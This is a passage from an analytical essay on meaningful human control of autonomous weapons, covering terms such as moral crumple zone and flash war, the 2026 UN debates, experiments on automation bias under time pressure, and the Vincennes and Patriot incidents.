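The term "moral crumple zone" often appears in the same discussions, but it describes what happens after a failure. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame for an accident they had little power to prevent, and this protects the system's reputation.

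One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Early news reports blamed human error, and operators had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator for a crucial water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which misled them. The plant's managers had also cut corners on testing valves. Elish's cases are civilian, but Bode applies the term to people who approve attacks.

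Suppose a reviewer with 58 seconds to decide approves a strike on the wrong house without examining the evidence. This is rubber-stamping, regardless of who is later blamed. The reviewer also becomes a moral crumple zone only if the inquiry blames them alone and ignores the commander who demanded 1,000 approvals a day.

Drinkall discusses the reverse, "agency laundering", in which people distance themselves from a morally suspect action by blaming an algorithm. After the same strike, the reviewer may feel that the computer decided, while the public concludes that the reviewer did. Amoroso and colleagues describe an incentive for analysts to follow the software because it is the safer choice, but it is safer only if superiors accept the software as an excuse.

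### When a quick approval is enough

A quick approval can be adequate if other people did most of the checking earlier. For example, a team may have spent two days investigating a house, so the officer only has to check live video for new arrivals.

A summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute calls this kind of earlier decision "prior control", and treats meaningful human control as something that several people exercise over time. Bode describes similar "life-cycle" models, which include the people who develop and test a system. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* gives a reason not to rely on the last person involved, warning that monitoring a weapon until impact is often a task at which people are likely to make deadly errors. The article's subtitle suggests "meaningful human certification" as an alternative to control.

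The argument is convincing when the earlier work covered the particular target and is still up to date. General testing of the software can't replace that work. Engineers can test a catapult launch thoroughly beforehand because launches are much alike, but a program that was right about the last 50 houses may be wrong about the next.

Dividing the work can also weaken moral engagement while it improves scrutiny, so a force could check a target thoroughly and still have nobody who feels responsible for the strike. Bandura observes that each part of a divided task seems harmless in itself, and that people attend to the details of their job rather than its meaning. Cummings suggests involving as few people as possible in a decision so that nobody can leave the responsibility to the group.

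Earlier vetting also takes staff time. If vetting a target properly takes an hour, vetting 1,000 targets a day would require 125 people working eight-hour shifts. Ten people would have less than five minutes per target, and the officer giving final approval would be relying on checks almost as hurried as the approval itself.

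## What is it called when machines act too fast for anyone to intervene?

There is no single accepted name for cases in which machines act too fast for anyone to intervene, however careful they are. This problem can remain even with more staff, who would give an officer more time to review a list of targets but would not delay a missile's arrival. Terms for parts of the problem describe anything from a supervisor's state of mind to a whole style of war, and some writers who use them regard machine speed as an advantage.

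### The out-of-the-loop problem

A person who supervises an automatic system and has to take over when it fails is often slower than someone who was already doing the job by hand. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). They had people make navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, and varied how much of the deciding the program did. When the program failed, people who had lost track of the situation took longer to decide what to do next. People kept better track of the situation when they had more control over the decisions.

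Endsley and Kiris thought the main reason was passivity, because watching a machine decide takes less active thought than deciding. Poor vigilance and fading skills can make the problem worse.

The term "out-of-the-loop problem" is confusing in debates about weapons, where a human is "out of the loop" if the weapon needs no human input at all. Psychologists use the term when a person supervising a machine no longer follows what it is doing. In weapons debates, that person would usually be described as "on the loop", because they can still veto the machine's actions. Keeping a human on the loop may therefore put that person in the position where the problem arises.

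The out-of-the-loop problem is a psychological state that researchers treat as a failure. It can occur even in slow systems, as when the operator of a chemical plant loses track of what is going on. Taking 20 seconds to work it out matters little at the plant, but a sailor could lose the ship in that time.

### A missile with 29 seconds to go

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 20 kilometres away, flying at 680 metres a second, about twice the speed of sound. The missile will arrive in about 29 seconds (20,000 ÷ 680), and the crew can spend only part of that time deciding.

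The remaining figures are made up for illustration. The ship's software takes five seconds to establish a steady track and another five to classify it as a hostile missile. An interceptor takes two seconds to launch and then averages 1,000 metres a second. It has to hit the missile at least three kilometres away, or the debris may hit the ship.

| Seconds after detection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Radar detects the missile |
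| 5 | The software has a steady track |
| 10 | The software classifies the track as hostile |
| 20 | Last moment to order a launch |
| 22 | The interceptor leaves the ship |
| 25 | The interceptor meets the missile three kilometres away |
| 29 | Without an interception, the missile hits |

An operator has ten seconds between the classification and the last moment to launch. That may be enough to check whether a friendly aircraft is due on that bearing, but not to ask another ship what it sees. If the operator needs eight seconds to catch up with the situation, only two are left. If four missiles arrive together, the operator has two and a half seconds for each.

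Each of the ten seconds the crew uses to decide also delays the launch, so the interceptor meets the missile closer to the ship. The crew has only one shot by this point. To have time to see whether the first interceptor has missed, which takes two seconds, and then fire another, it would have to order the first launch about eight seconds after detection. The software has not finished classifying the missile by then, so even an instant decision after classification would come too late for a second shot.

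The time a person has depends heavily on the missile's speed and on how early the radar detects it. If the missile flew at 300 metres a second, a person would have about 42 seconds instead of ten. If the radar detected the faster missile at ten kilometres, half the original distance, the last moment to launch would come about five seconds after detection, while the software was still working. The person would then have no time, and the ship would have to rely on a short-range gun.

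This limit is physical, and better training or a clearer screen could save only a few seconds. The nearest established term is nominal control. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper by Boardman and McNeish from Britain's defence research laboratory, applies the term where people have too little time, understanding or ability to influence a system in an informed way. The paper also describes six dimensions of control from earlier NATO research, including time, understanding the system and being able to predict what it will do. Each dimension is a matter of degree, so a crew with ten seconds might have little control on one and a good deal on another.

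A crew switches on an autonomous gun because it can fire before anyone could object, so firing that quickly is not necessarily a failure. It is a failure if the target turns out to be an airliner.

### Flash war

Paul Scharre's term "flash war" describes a conflict that nobody chose, unlike the missile attack in that example. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre, who co-wrote the 2015 paper on meaningful human control with Horowitz, compares a flash war to the flash crash of 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones index of American shares fell by almost 1,000 points, about 9%, and regained most of the loss, largely within half an hour. Automated trading programs helped drive the fall by reacting to each other's sales.

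The military version might begin with two fleets using automated defences to monitor each other. One side's software detects radar jamming, classifies it as the start of an attack and fires at the jammer. The other side's software detects the launch and fires back. Each system may be working as designed, so testing either one alone would not reveal the danger.

In a harmless example from 2011, two Amazon booksellers used programs to price a biology textbook. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, and the book eventually cost more than $23 million. Speed did not cause this runaway, because the programs changed their prices only about once a day. The sellers had time to step in but did not notice. In a flash war, events would move too fast for people to step in even if they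 were watching.

Flash war is an escalation process, and Scharre treats it as a failure. The analogy with markets is limited because trading programs can exchange thousands of orders in a second, whereas missiles take time to fly and ships run out of them. Two fleets might need several minutes to do what trading programs do in seconds, which could give a commander time to order a halt. Cyberattacks would not have that delay.

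The flash crash is also a weaker comparison when it comes to remedies. During the crash, an automatic safeguard at a Chicago exchange paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, after which prices began to recover. Exchanges can do this because they run the market. Scharre points out that war has no referee to call a time-out, so rivals would have to agree on a pause beforehand and trust each other to observe it.

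### Hyperwar, the battlefield singularity and momentum

In *On Hyperwar* (2017), John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, who founded an AI company, describe a conflict in which humans make almost none of the decisions. The article opens with a fictional American destroyer that fails to see an incoming drone swarm because a cyberattack has disabled its sensors. Allen and Husain want the United States to prepare for such fast warfare rather than oppose building drone swarms, because they think the side that can fight at that pace will have a large advantage.

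Hyperwar is a style of war, and it may involve no malfunction. Its definition includes the absence of human decisions, which Article 36 would call a loss of control. Supporters can reply that people still decide whether to start such a war and what the machines may attack. That is a form of control, but it would be hard to exercise if the first sign of war were the destruction of one's own ships.

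Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a report for an American think tank, examines Chinese military writing on AI. Some Chinese strategists expected warfare to reach a "singularity", at which human thinking could no longer keep up with the speed of combat and decisions. They treated it less as a failure than as a turning point that an army should prepare for, ideally before its rivals do. Kania was also concerned about the risks.

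Different kinds of warfare will probably not all cross this threshold at the same time. Ships' crews reached it decades ago in defence against some missiles. An army deciding whether to bomb a bridge that will still be there next week is nowhere near it, unless its commanders have chosen to hurry.

A March 2026 paper hosted by NATO's lessons-learned centre uses a newer term, "automation momentum". The metaphor suggests a process that gets harder to stop the longer it runs. Suppose that by the time an officer sees a request to strike, software has already moved the drones, cleared the airspace and assigned the missiles. The officer may have a full minute to refuse, but would be under pressure to approve because refusing means undoing all of it. The term sounds like a warning, although attacking armies try hard to keep their momentum.

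Annett and Giordano (2026) describe a more gradual failure in *Losing the Loop*, an article from the US National Defense University. They are concerned with AI that moves from analysing information to directing what people do, and they argue that growing autonomy can erode the human decision loop. On this account, an army could lose control over several years without anyone being too slow to intervene.

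### Singapore's objection

Governments confronted the physical limit on human intervention when they debated Ireland's proposal that people keep the capacity to give effect to their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". According to the United Nations transcript of the morning of 1 September 2026, Ireland's representative said that the longer a weapon operates, the wider the gap between the human judgment and the use of force, so a decision made once, before activation, becomes less and less meaningful. Ireland said it was not asking for constant direct control, and that armed forces already met its standard.

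Singapore objected that a human is unlikely to have the "cognitive ability or the capacity to intervene meaningfully" in the few seconds available in air defence. It also objected that Ireland's wording seemed to imply constant control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy.

The missile example supports the practical objection. A rule that guaranteed the crew 15 seconds to decide would leave no time to launch, which is why ARI's proposed minimum delay exempts systems that shoot down incoming projectiles. But a crew may leave a defensive system on for hours, most of them with no missile approaching. Norway's reply, that people only need to be able to apply a judgment when the law requires one, makes more sense for those hours. An airliner flying at 250 metres a second that appeared 20 kilometres from the ship would take 80 seconds to arrive, so the crew could put the system on hold. The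 crew would keep some control over the system's operation even though it could not intervene in a ten-second engagement.

The disagreement is therefore partly about whether "throughout the operation" means at some point during those hours or at every instant. Germany and Finland both wanted to delete the phrase because it could mean at every instant. Finland observed, in the United Nations transcript of the afternoon, that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can call off the attack. This is true of a bullet, but it does not follow that the point may come at any time. An army that launches a drone with no radio link has chosen to put it at the moment of launch.

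Neither reading solves the hardest case, in which the airliner and a missile approach together and the crew has only a few seconds to choose between holding fire and defending the ship.

### How long does an advance decision stay good?

The other answer to Singapore is that people can exercise control beforehand, through limits on where a weapon operates, for how long and against what. Boardman and McNeish think this "prior control" may be the only feasible kind when a system has to respond too quickly, when an enemy jams the radio link, or when there are more systems than people can supervise. They add the demanding condition that the people who set the limits must allow for the moral, ethical and legal situations that could come up later.

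This is more demanding in some settings than in others. Suppose a commander wants to send a drone to hunt tanks in a patch of desert, and reconnaissance shows there are no civilians within 25 kilometres. Cars in the area travel at up to 50 kilometres an hour, so none can reach the patch for half an hour. If the drone switches itself off after 30 minutes, the commander's judgment that no civilians will be nearby is about as reliable as the reconnaissance. If the drone hunts for three hours, the judgment is mostly a guess. In a town, where civilians may be around the corner, the judgment could be out of date before the drone arrives.

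Ireland was therefore right that an advance decision loses value over time, though how much time passes matters less than what could have changed. Letting a weapon operate for a week in an empty, closed stretch of sea may be safer than letting it operate for ten minutes in a market town. Advance control suits missile defence at sea well because few civilian objects approach a ship at twice the speed of sound, so the crew can describe the target in advance with little risk of the system mistaking something else for it.

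Limits on targets have a similar weakness when a target's status can change. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers temporarily and then returns to carrying only civilians. An army could lawfully treat the bus as a military objective while it carries soldiers, but a drone that strikes it afterwards would hit a protected object. The ICRC therefore wants to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles.

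This would remove much of the risk of a target changing status, because a tank does not become a civilian vehicle within a few hours. It would not deal with changes around the target. If refugees stop beside the tank, it is still a military objective, but the expected harm to them may now be excessive. A weapon that recognises only tanks will not detect the refugees, so a person or another system has to.

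Norway favoured limiting the number of attacks, but Italy doubted that this would be an effective form of control and thought it could lead to a proliferation of systems. An army allowed only one attack per drone could send 20 drones.

The United States acknowledged Ireland's concern about long gaps between judgment and effect. It suggested adding measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an attack, or to monitor the weapon and intervene, but only "to the extent feasible". That qualifier might mean nothing is required for a drone that cannot receive messages. The suggestion would be stronger if feasibility included what the army could have built, such as a better radio link, as well as what operators can do after launch.

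### Why an off switch may not be enough

The GGE's list of measures includes the ability to deactivate a weapon "in a timely manner". Before an operator can stop a faulty weapon, the fault has to become visible, and the operator has to notice it, understand it and send a command that reaches the weapon. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 even though they had human crews.

The damage a weapon does before it stops is roughly its rate of attack multiplied by this delay. A Phalanx gun fires 75 rounds a second, so if its operator takes five seconds to stop it, it will have fired 375 rounds, and the operator will probably be too late to save an aircraft in its path.

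Some faults may stay hidden for much longer. Suppose a group of drones mistakes tractors for tanks and reports each one as a destroyed tank. The supervisor sees a successful mission and has no reason to press the switch. If other video reveals the mistake after ten minutes, drones that attack once a minute will have destroyed ten tractors, and drones that attack ten times a minute will have destroyed a hundred. The switch works in both cases, but a faster weapon does more damage before anyone has a reason to press it.

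The United States thought "in a timely manner" was the wrong concept because IHL does not set abstract time limits on the operation of weapons. It preferred measures to deactivate a weapon, where feasible, once it no longer serves the military purpose for which it was activated. Such measures suit a drone that is still active after a battle, but they would do little about the tractors, because the supervisor believes the drones are still serving their purpose.

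A weapon that can stop itself does not need a person to notice the problem. China mentioned that some small weapons deactivate automatically when they lose their connection, and Finland argued that a weapon's onboard intelligence can abort an attack at any point, even when a person no longer could. These safeguards only work if the weapon can detect the problem. A drone whose camera system has mistaken a tractor for a tank will not detect the error, but a timer, or a boundary it checks by satellite navigation, can still stop it.

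Timers and boundaries limit the damage from unforeseen faults, much as the five-second pause did in Chicago. They are harder to use in air defence. A gun that had to wait for permission after every burst would be less likely to destroy an airliner, but the next missile might arrive while the gun waited.

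## What have experiments measured?

Arithmetic can show that a crew has no time to intervene, but experiments are needed to find out what people do when they have a few seconds or a few minutes. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people accept wrong advice from machines, but the evidence is mixed on whether shorter deadlines make them accept more of it. One small military experiment also tested whether being rushed changes how responsible people feel.

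### The founding experiment

The best-known early experiment on automation bias is one of Skitka's cockpit simulations, published in 1999 with Mosier and Mark Burdick, a NASA researcher. Eighty students followed a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. They had to press a button at each of 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and gave instructions. The aid missed six events and, at six others, gave wrong instructions that contradicted the instruments, which were always accurate.

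Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. About 23% followed all six, and only one student followed none.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) says the gap between the aided and unaided students should worry cockpit designers. But the aided students handled more events correctly overall, 88.7 out of 100 compared with 83.7 for the unaided students. A student who always obeyed the aid and never looked at an instrument would have scored 88, about the same as the aided students.

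The students had ten seconds to respond to a gauge before it returned to normal. Both groups had the same limit, so the experiment cannot show whether a shorter one would have caused more errors.

### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a military task and a much larger sample of about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's armed forces or to an adversary's.

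After five practice rounds, each person completed ten test rounds with a time limit. In most of these, they gave an answer, received a recommendation and could then change their answer. The recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described in the instructions as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. Horowitz and Kahn randomised whether the recommendation was correct.

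Participants switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. Randomised advice contradicts a person's first answer only about half the time, so the rate was higher in rounds where the advice disagreed with them.

Reliance on the AI first rose and then fell as people's background in AI increased. Horowitz and Kahn measured background with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. They estimated that people with the lowest scores switched after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with a peak of 25% for those with moderate scores and 16% for those with the highest. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

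The pattern is plausible, but switching is not the same as automation bias, since someone who switches to a correct answer has used the advice well. The estimate for real experts is also based on few people. Possible scores on the index ranged from 0 to 1, and three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31.

People who got every practice round wrong switched their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for people who got every round right. The most persuasive adviser was a well-trained human analyst, so some of what looks like deference to machines may be deference to any adviser with good credentials.

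People changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds allowed seven seconds instead of ten, but they also hid more of the aircraft, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from haste.

### Cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main results come from the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against the picture.

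| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Average AI background (0 to 1) | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The civilians over-relied on the AI more than twice as often as the cadets (9.0% of rounds with AI advice, against 3.9%). Both figures are low partly because they include rounds in which the AI's advice was right. The last row, from a separate analysis, covers only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, so it better shows how often wrong advice misled people. The cadets' result may be even better than it looks, because wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right, and the cadets' first answers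 were probably right more often.

The result on under-reliance is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that algorithm aversion was about equally common in both groups, and far more common than automation bias. But they seem to have counted every round in which the AI was right and the participant did not switch, including rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. If so, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as averse to algorithms. The reported total of 516 rounds fits this reading, because if 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds and received AI advice in four ninths of them, they received advice in about 524 rounds. The experiment therefore does not establish that either group often rejected good advice.

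It is also unclear why the cadets followed bad advice less often. Exposure to AI alone does not seem to explain the difference. When Kahn and colleagues controlled for AI background, trust in AI, practice accuracy, age and sex, only membership of the West Point group made a significant difference.

The cadets did pay more attention to an adviser's credentials. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested, which made almost no difference to the civilians. The cadets were also more enthusiastic than the civilians about AI's benefits, but more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans. The civilians clearly tended to agree that it is.

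Training could explain this, but West Point also selects its students, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. The civilians took the test in 2022, when far fewer people had used an AI chatbot. Testing the same cadets before and after an AI course, alongside a group that did not take it, would better isolate the effect of training.

### What happens when people have less time

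Shorter deadlines usually make people rely more on automation. In some experiments they also make people accept more wrong advice, while in others they make no detectable difference.

The clearest evidence that time pressure does harm comes from Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*. Participants assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting automated advice, with either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. With 12 seconds, they used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, report that the hurried participants also detected fewer of the automation's errors. Making the automation more transparent improved people's decisions but did not cancel the effects of the shorter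 time limit.

The effect was more complicated in the tumour-cell experiment by Rosbach and colleagues. In it, 28 pathology professionals estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half of the images in each round had a ten-second countdown. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for a certain DNA test.

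The professionals gave up a correct estimate for the AI's wrong one in 19 of 280 cases with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, or about 7% in each condition. An experiment of this size would probably have missed an increase from 7% to 10%. A broader measure, average reliance on the AI, rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the countdown, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate).

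When the professionals accepted a wrong answer, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 points without it. This is weak evidence that haste makes the bias more severe, because each condition had only 19 cases and the errors varied widely.

Across all images, professionals who had both the AI and the countdown were off by an average of 12.2 percentage points, compared with 13.6 when they had neither. A hurried person with useful software may therefore do slightly better than an unhurried person without it, even though the software introduces some new mistakes.

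Extra time can even worsen performance if people use it to reject good advice. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes earlier work in which people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and performed worse than the aid alone. People under time pressure tended to follow the aid and performed as well as it did or better. Rice and colleagues found that such compliance worsens performance when the automation is unreliable.

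Researchers disagree about how to describe some of these results. In a luggage-screening experiment, people had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray. Salatino and colleagues cite it as evidence that time pressure does harm, noting that participants agreed with many incorrect recommendations. Rosbach and colleagues cite it as a case in which people relied less on automation when time was short. Time pressure also worsened the performance of people who had no automation, which suggests that it made people worse at finding forbidden items, whether or not it made them defer more to the automation. In a second version, people inspected the X-ray before they saw the advice, and time pressure then worsened the performance only of those working without automation.

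Experiments need a comparison group that works at the same pace without advice. Otherwise, people might make more mistakes only because they see less in five seconds than in ten.

These experiments varied the seconds available for each decision, not the number of decisions. That makes them more relevant to a ship's crew facing a missile than to a reviewer with 1,000 targets to approve in a day.

### Deference without a deadline

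People can defer to a machine even without time pressure. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed 135 people a rapid series of images marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall, with no time limit, whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian. A humanoid robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile.

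When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and in 61.9% of cases their decision about whether to kill went against their first identification. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in those rounds. The robot had told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs.

These rates are striking, but the participants had no way to check the robot's answer. They had seen each original image for only 0.65 seconds, although they were not rushed in making their decision. Under the stricter definition that Kahn and colleagues use, this is dependence on advice and not automation bias. Participants who changed their answer had also been less confident in their first one, averaging 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. The robot's advice was worthless, but participants could not discover that during the task, and it can be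 reasonable to listen to a second opinion when unsure.

A human adviser may have as much influence as a robot. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, assigned 62 American military cadets to work with either a robot or a human adviser for three months. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 49% of those with a robot and 48% of those with a human changed their answer. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer changed it again.

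Such movement suggests that even moral judgments can depend on which recommendation a person heard last. It is not necessarily a mistake, because the dilemma had no correct answer and the advice may have raised a consideration the cadets found persuasive. The experiment didn't vary the time available, so it shows only that advice can have this influence without a deadline.

### Do hurried people feel less responsible?

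Salatino and colleagues had 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels play drone operators who had to decide whether to attack a group of enemies. In some scenarios an attack was clearly justified, in others it was clearly wrong, and in the "moral" scenarios an attack could harm civilians while holding back could endanger allied troops. Participants had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide, and an AI advised them in half of the blocks. After each decision they rated how responsible they felt, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (fully).

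| Condition | Average responsibility rating |
|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 73.3 |
| 4 seconds | 70.8 |
| Without AI | 75.2 |
| With AI | 69.1 |

Both differences were statistically significant, but the effect of haste was tiny, at about 2.4 points on a 200-point scale. It was slightly larger in the moral scenarios, at 3.5 points. Advice from the AI had a larger effect than the time limit, lowering the ratings by about 6 points. If hurried people were shifting responsibility to the machine, haste would be expected to strengthen the AI's effect, but the results do not show that it did.

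Salatino and colleagues also do not report that time pressure or AI advice changed how often participants attacked. They expected time pressure to make people rely more on the AI, but their published results do not include how often people followed its advice.

This is evidence that pace can affect a person's sense of responsibility, but it does not show that speed causes moral detachment. A participant who had only four seconds had less control over the decision, so a slightly lower responsibility rating might be accurate. A person can also feel less responsible for a death and still be horrified by it.

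A single rating scale is not enough to establish whether someone is morally engaged. In a related experiment, reported in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025), participants said they felt less responsible when they worked with an AI, but an indirect measure of whether they felt in control of their actions rose in morally difficult situations.

### What a laboratory leaves out

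No lives depended on the decisions participants made in these experiments. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and cadets received bonus points worth 0.1% of their course marks for completing it. Holbrook and colleagues say they designed their task to create a sense of grave stakes, not to model real military targeting.

It is hard to know which way this distorts the results. Real danger might make people check more carefully, or it might frighten them into accepting the first answer they see. An analyst who fears legal blame may also check more carefully, or may follow the software to have an excuse.

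In a simulator study of airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that trying to make the pilots feel accountable did not significantly affect their performance. But the pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. This may only mean that careful people also feel accountable. If the feeling does help, the study suggests that a superior cannot easily produce it by telling someone they are responsible.

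Automated advice is also wrong unusually often in laboratory experiments. In the aircraft experiments it was wrong about half the time, and an army would presumably not keep using software with that error rate. People tend to miss more errors when automation is consistently accurate, so these experiments may understate how easily an analyst would accept an error from a system that is usually right.

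Participants also mostly worked alone. They had no superior waiting for an answer, no daily quota and no colleague who had already approved the target. Each of these could encourage rubber-stamping. Kahn and colleagues suggest using teams in laboratory experiments to study what happens when an army tells its staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies.

### Which terms have a measured effect behind them?

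Some terms in this debate describe things that experiments have measured. Others describe plausible effects that these experiments did not test, or events that no experiment on individuals could reproduce.

| Term | Evidence from experiments |
|---|---|
| Automation bias | Measured repeatedly, both when people follow wrong advice and when they miss what a machine fails to flag |
| Automation bias made worse by speed | Mixed |
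| Algorithm aversion | Measured, but the West Point figures probably overstate it |
| Out-of-the-loop problem | Measured, in people's slower decisions after automation fails |
| Moral buffer | Partly measured, as slightly lower felt responsibility with AI advice |
| "Speed-induced detachment" | One small effect on felt responsibility |
| Rubber-stamping | Plausible, but these experiments recorded answers and not whether people had examined the evidence |
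| Moral deskilling | Plausible, but a test would have to follow people for years |
| Nominal control | A feature of a job, not of the person doing it |
| Moral crumple zone | Depends on how others assign blame after an accident |
| Flash war | Arises between opposing systems |

The gap on rubber-stamping would be the easiest to fill. Researchers could record whether people open the supporting images before they approve a target, and how long they look at them. Asking people afterwards would be less reliable. Pilots in the study by Mosier and colleagues sometimes "remembered" cues that had not been there, so an analyst could sincerely claim to have seen evidence that never appeared on the screen.

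The last three terms in the table need other methods. An auditor can assess nominal control by comparing the time and information a job provides with what a proper check requires. Researchers can find moral crumple zones in the records of inquiries and trials. Engineers can look for a flash war by running two sides' software against each other in a simulation, provided that both sides share it or the engineers can guess how it behaves.

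## What do real incidents show, and how have they been labelled?

Real incidents involve pressures that experiments leave out, but investigators can't rerun an incident with more time or without the software. They have to infer the cause, often from secret records. Four cases come up repeatedly in the debate about human control, and writers who agree on most of the facts label them differently. A weapon apparently fired without a human order in only one incident, the second of two Patriot shootdowns in 2003.

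### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from a joint civilian and military airfield. The crew mistook the Airbus for an F-14 fighter and fired two missiles at it. All 290 people aboard died.

The flight lasted seven minutes, according to MiGFlug's *The Iran Air 655 Tragedy* (2026). The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that the captain, Will Rogers, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first seeing the aircraft as a possible threat and deciding to fire. The gunboats took up much of his attention during that time.

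Aegis, the ship's network of radars and computers, recorded largely correct data. According to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the recordings show the airliner climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification code. But crew members reported a code associated with Iranian F-14s. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reports that they also misread the aircraft's altitude, speed and bearing, and concluded that it was descending towards them at the speed of a fighter. The crew of another American warship, the Sides, was watching the same aircraft and judged it non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired. Unlike the Vincennes, the Sides was not fighting gunboats, so lack of time was probably not the whole explanation.

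Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said Rogers "never received the clear evidence" needed to establish that the aircraft had *not* come to join the fight, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. In other words, Rogers was going to fire unless somebody showed that the aircraft was harmless. That default makes an attack more likely when time is short, because the order to fire stands if nobody finishes checking the aircraft.

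The USS Vincennes shootdown is usually labelled human error. Time used that label in its headline, *Blaming Men, Not Machines*, when the findings leaked. The Cove lists stress, target fixation and unconscious distortion of information. *How Missed Details Led to the USS Vincennes Incident*, a book excerpt in Utne Reader, uses "expectancy bias", roughly, seeing what one expects to see. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on military accidents, traces the shootdown to flaws in how the armed forces buy and develop software.

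Kahn and colleagues use the Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's good advice. The label fits poorly, because Aegis seems to have given the crew data, which they misread, but no conclusion for them to reject. The Cove's account suggests that the crew identified the flight manually, and that Aegis might have matched it to a friendly track if they had used the automatic mode.

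Calling a mistake algorithm aversion implies that crews should trust the computer more, while calling it misreading implies that they need clearer screens. Crowe blamed stress but also recommended making vital data such as altitude easier for a captain to see. "Human error" and "poor design" can therefore both accurately describe the same mistake.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

The Patriot is a ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriots shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot.

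In the first case, the computer classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They received no identification signal from the aircraft, and the software's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew had no wider picture of the air traffic. The army had also trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

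The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course. This is unusually direct evidence that haste mattered. But waiting was risky, because a real missile would have been heading for the crew's own radar.

Paul Scharre describes the second case in *Army of None*. The Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" in case they had to fire. Nobody ordered the system to fire, but it was in automatic mode, so it launched missiles as soon as the launchers were ready, and they hit the F/A-18.

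People failed in different ways in the two shootdowns, although writers often treat them as one case. The first crew approved a wrong classification, which could be automation bias. In the second case, people did not realise that their command would cause a launch, so giving them longer to approve it would not have helped.

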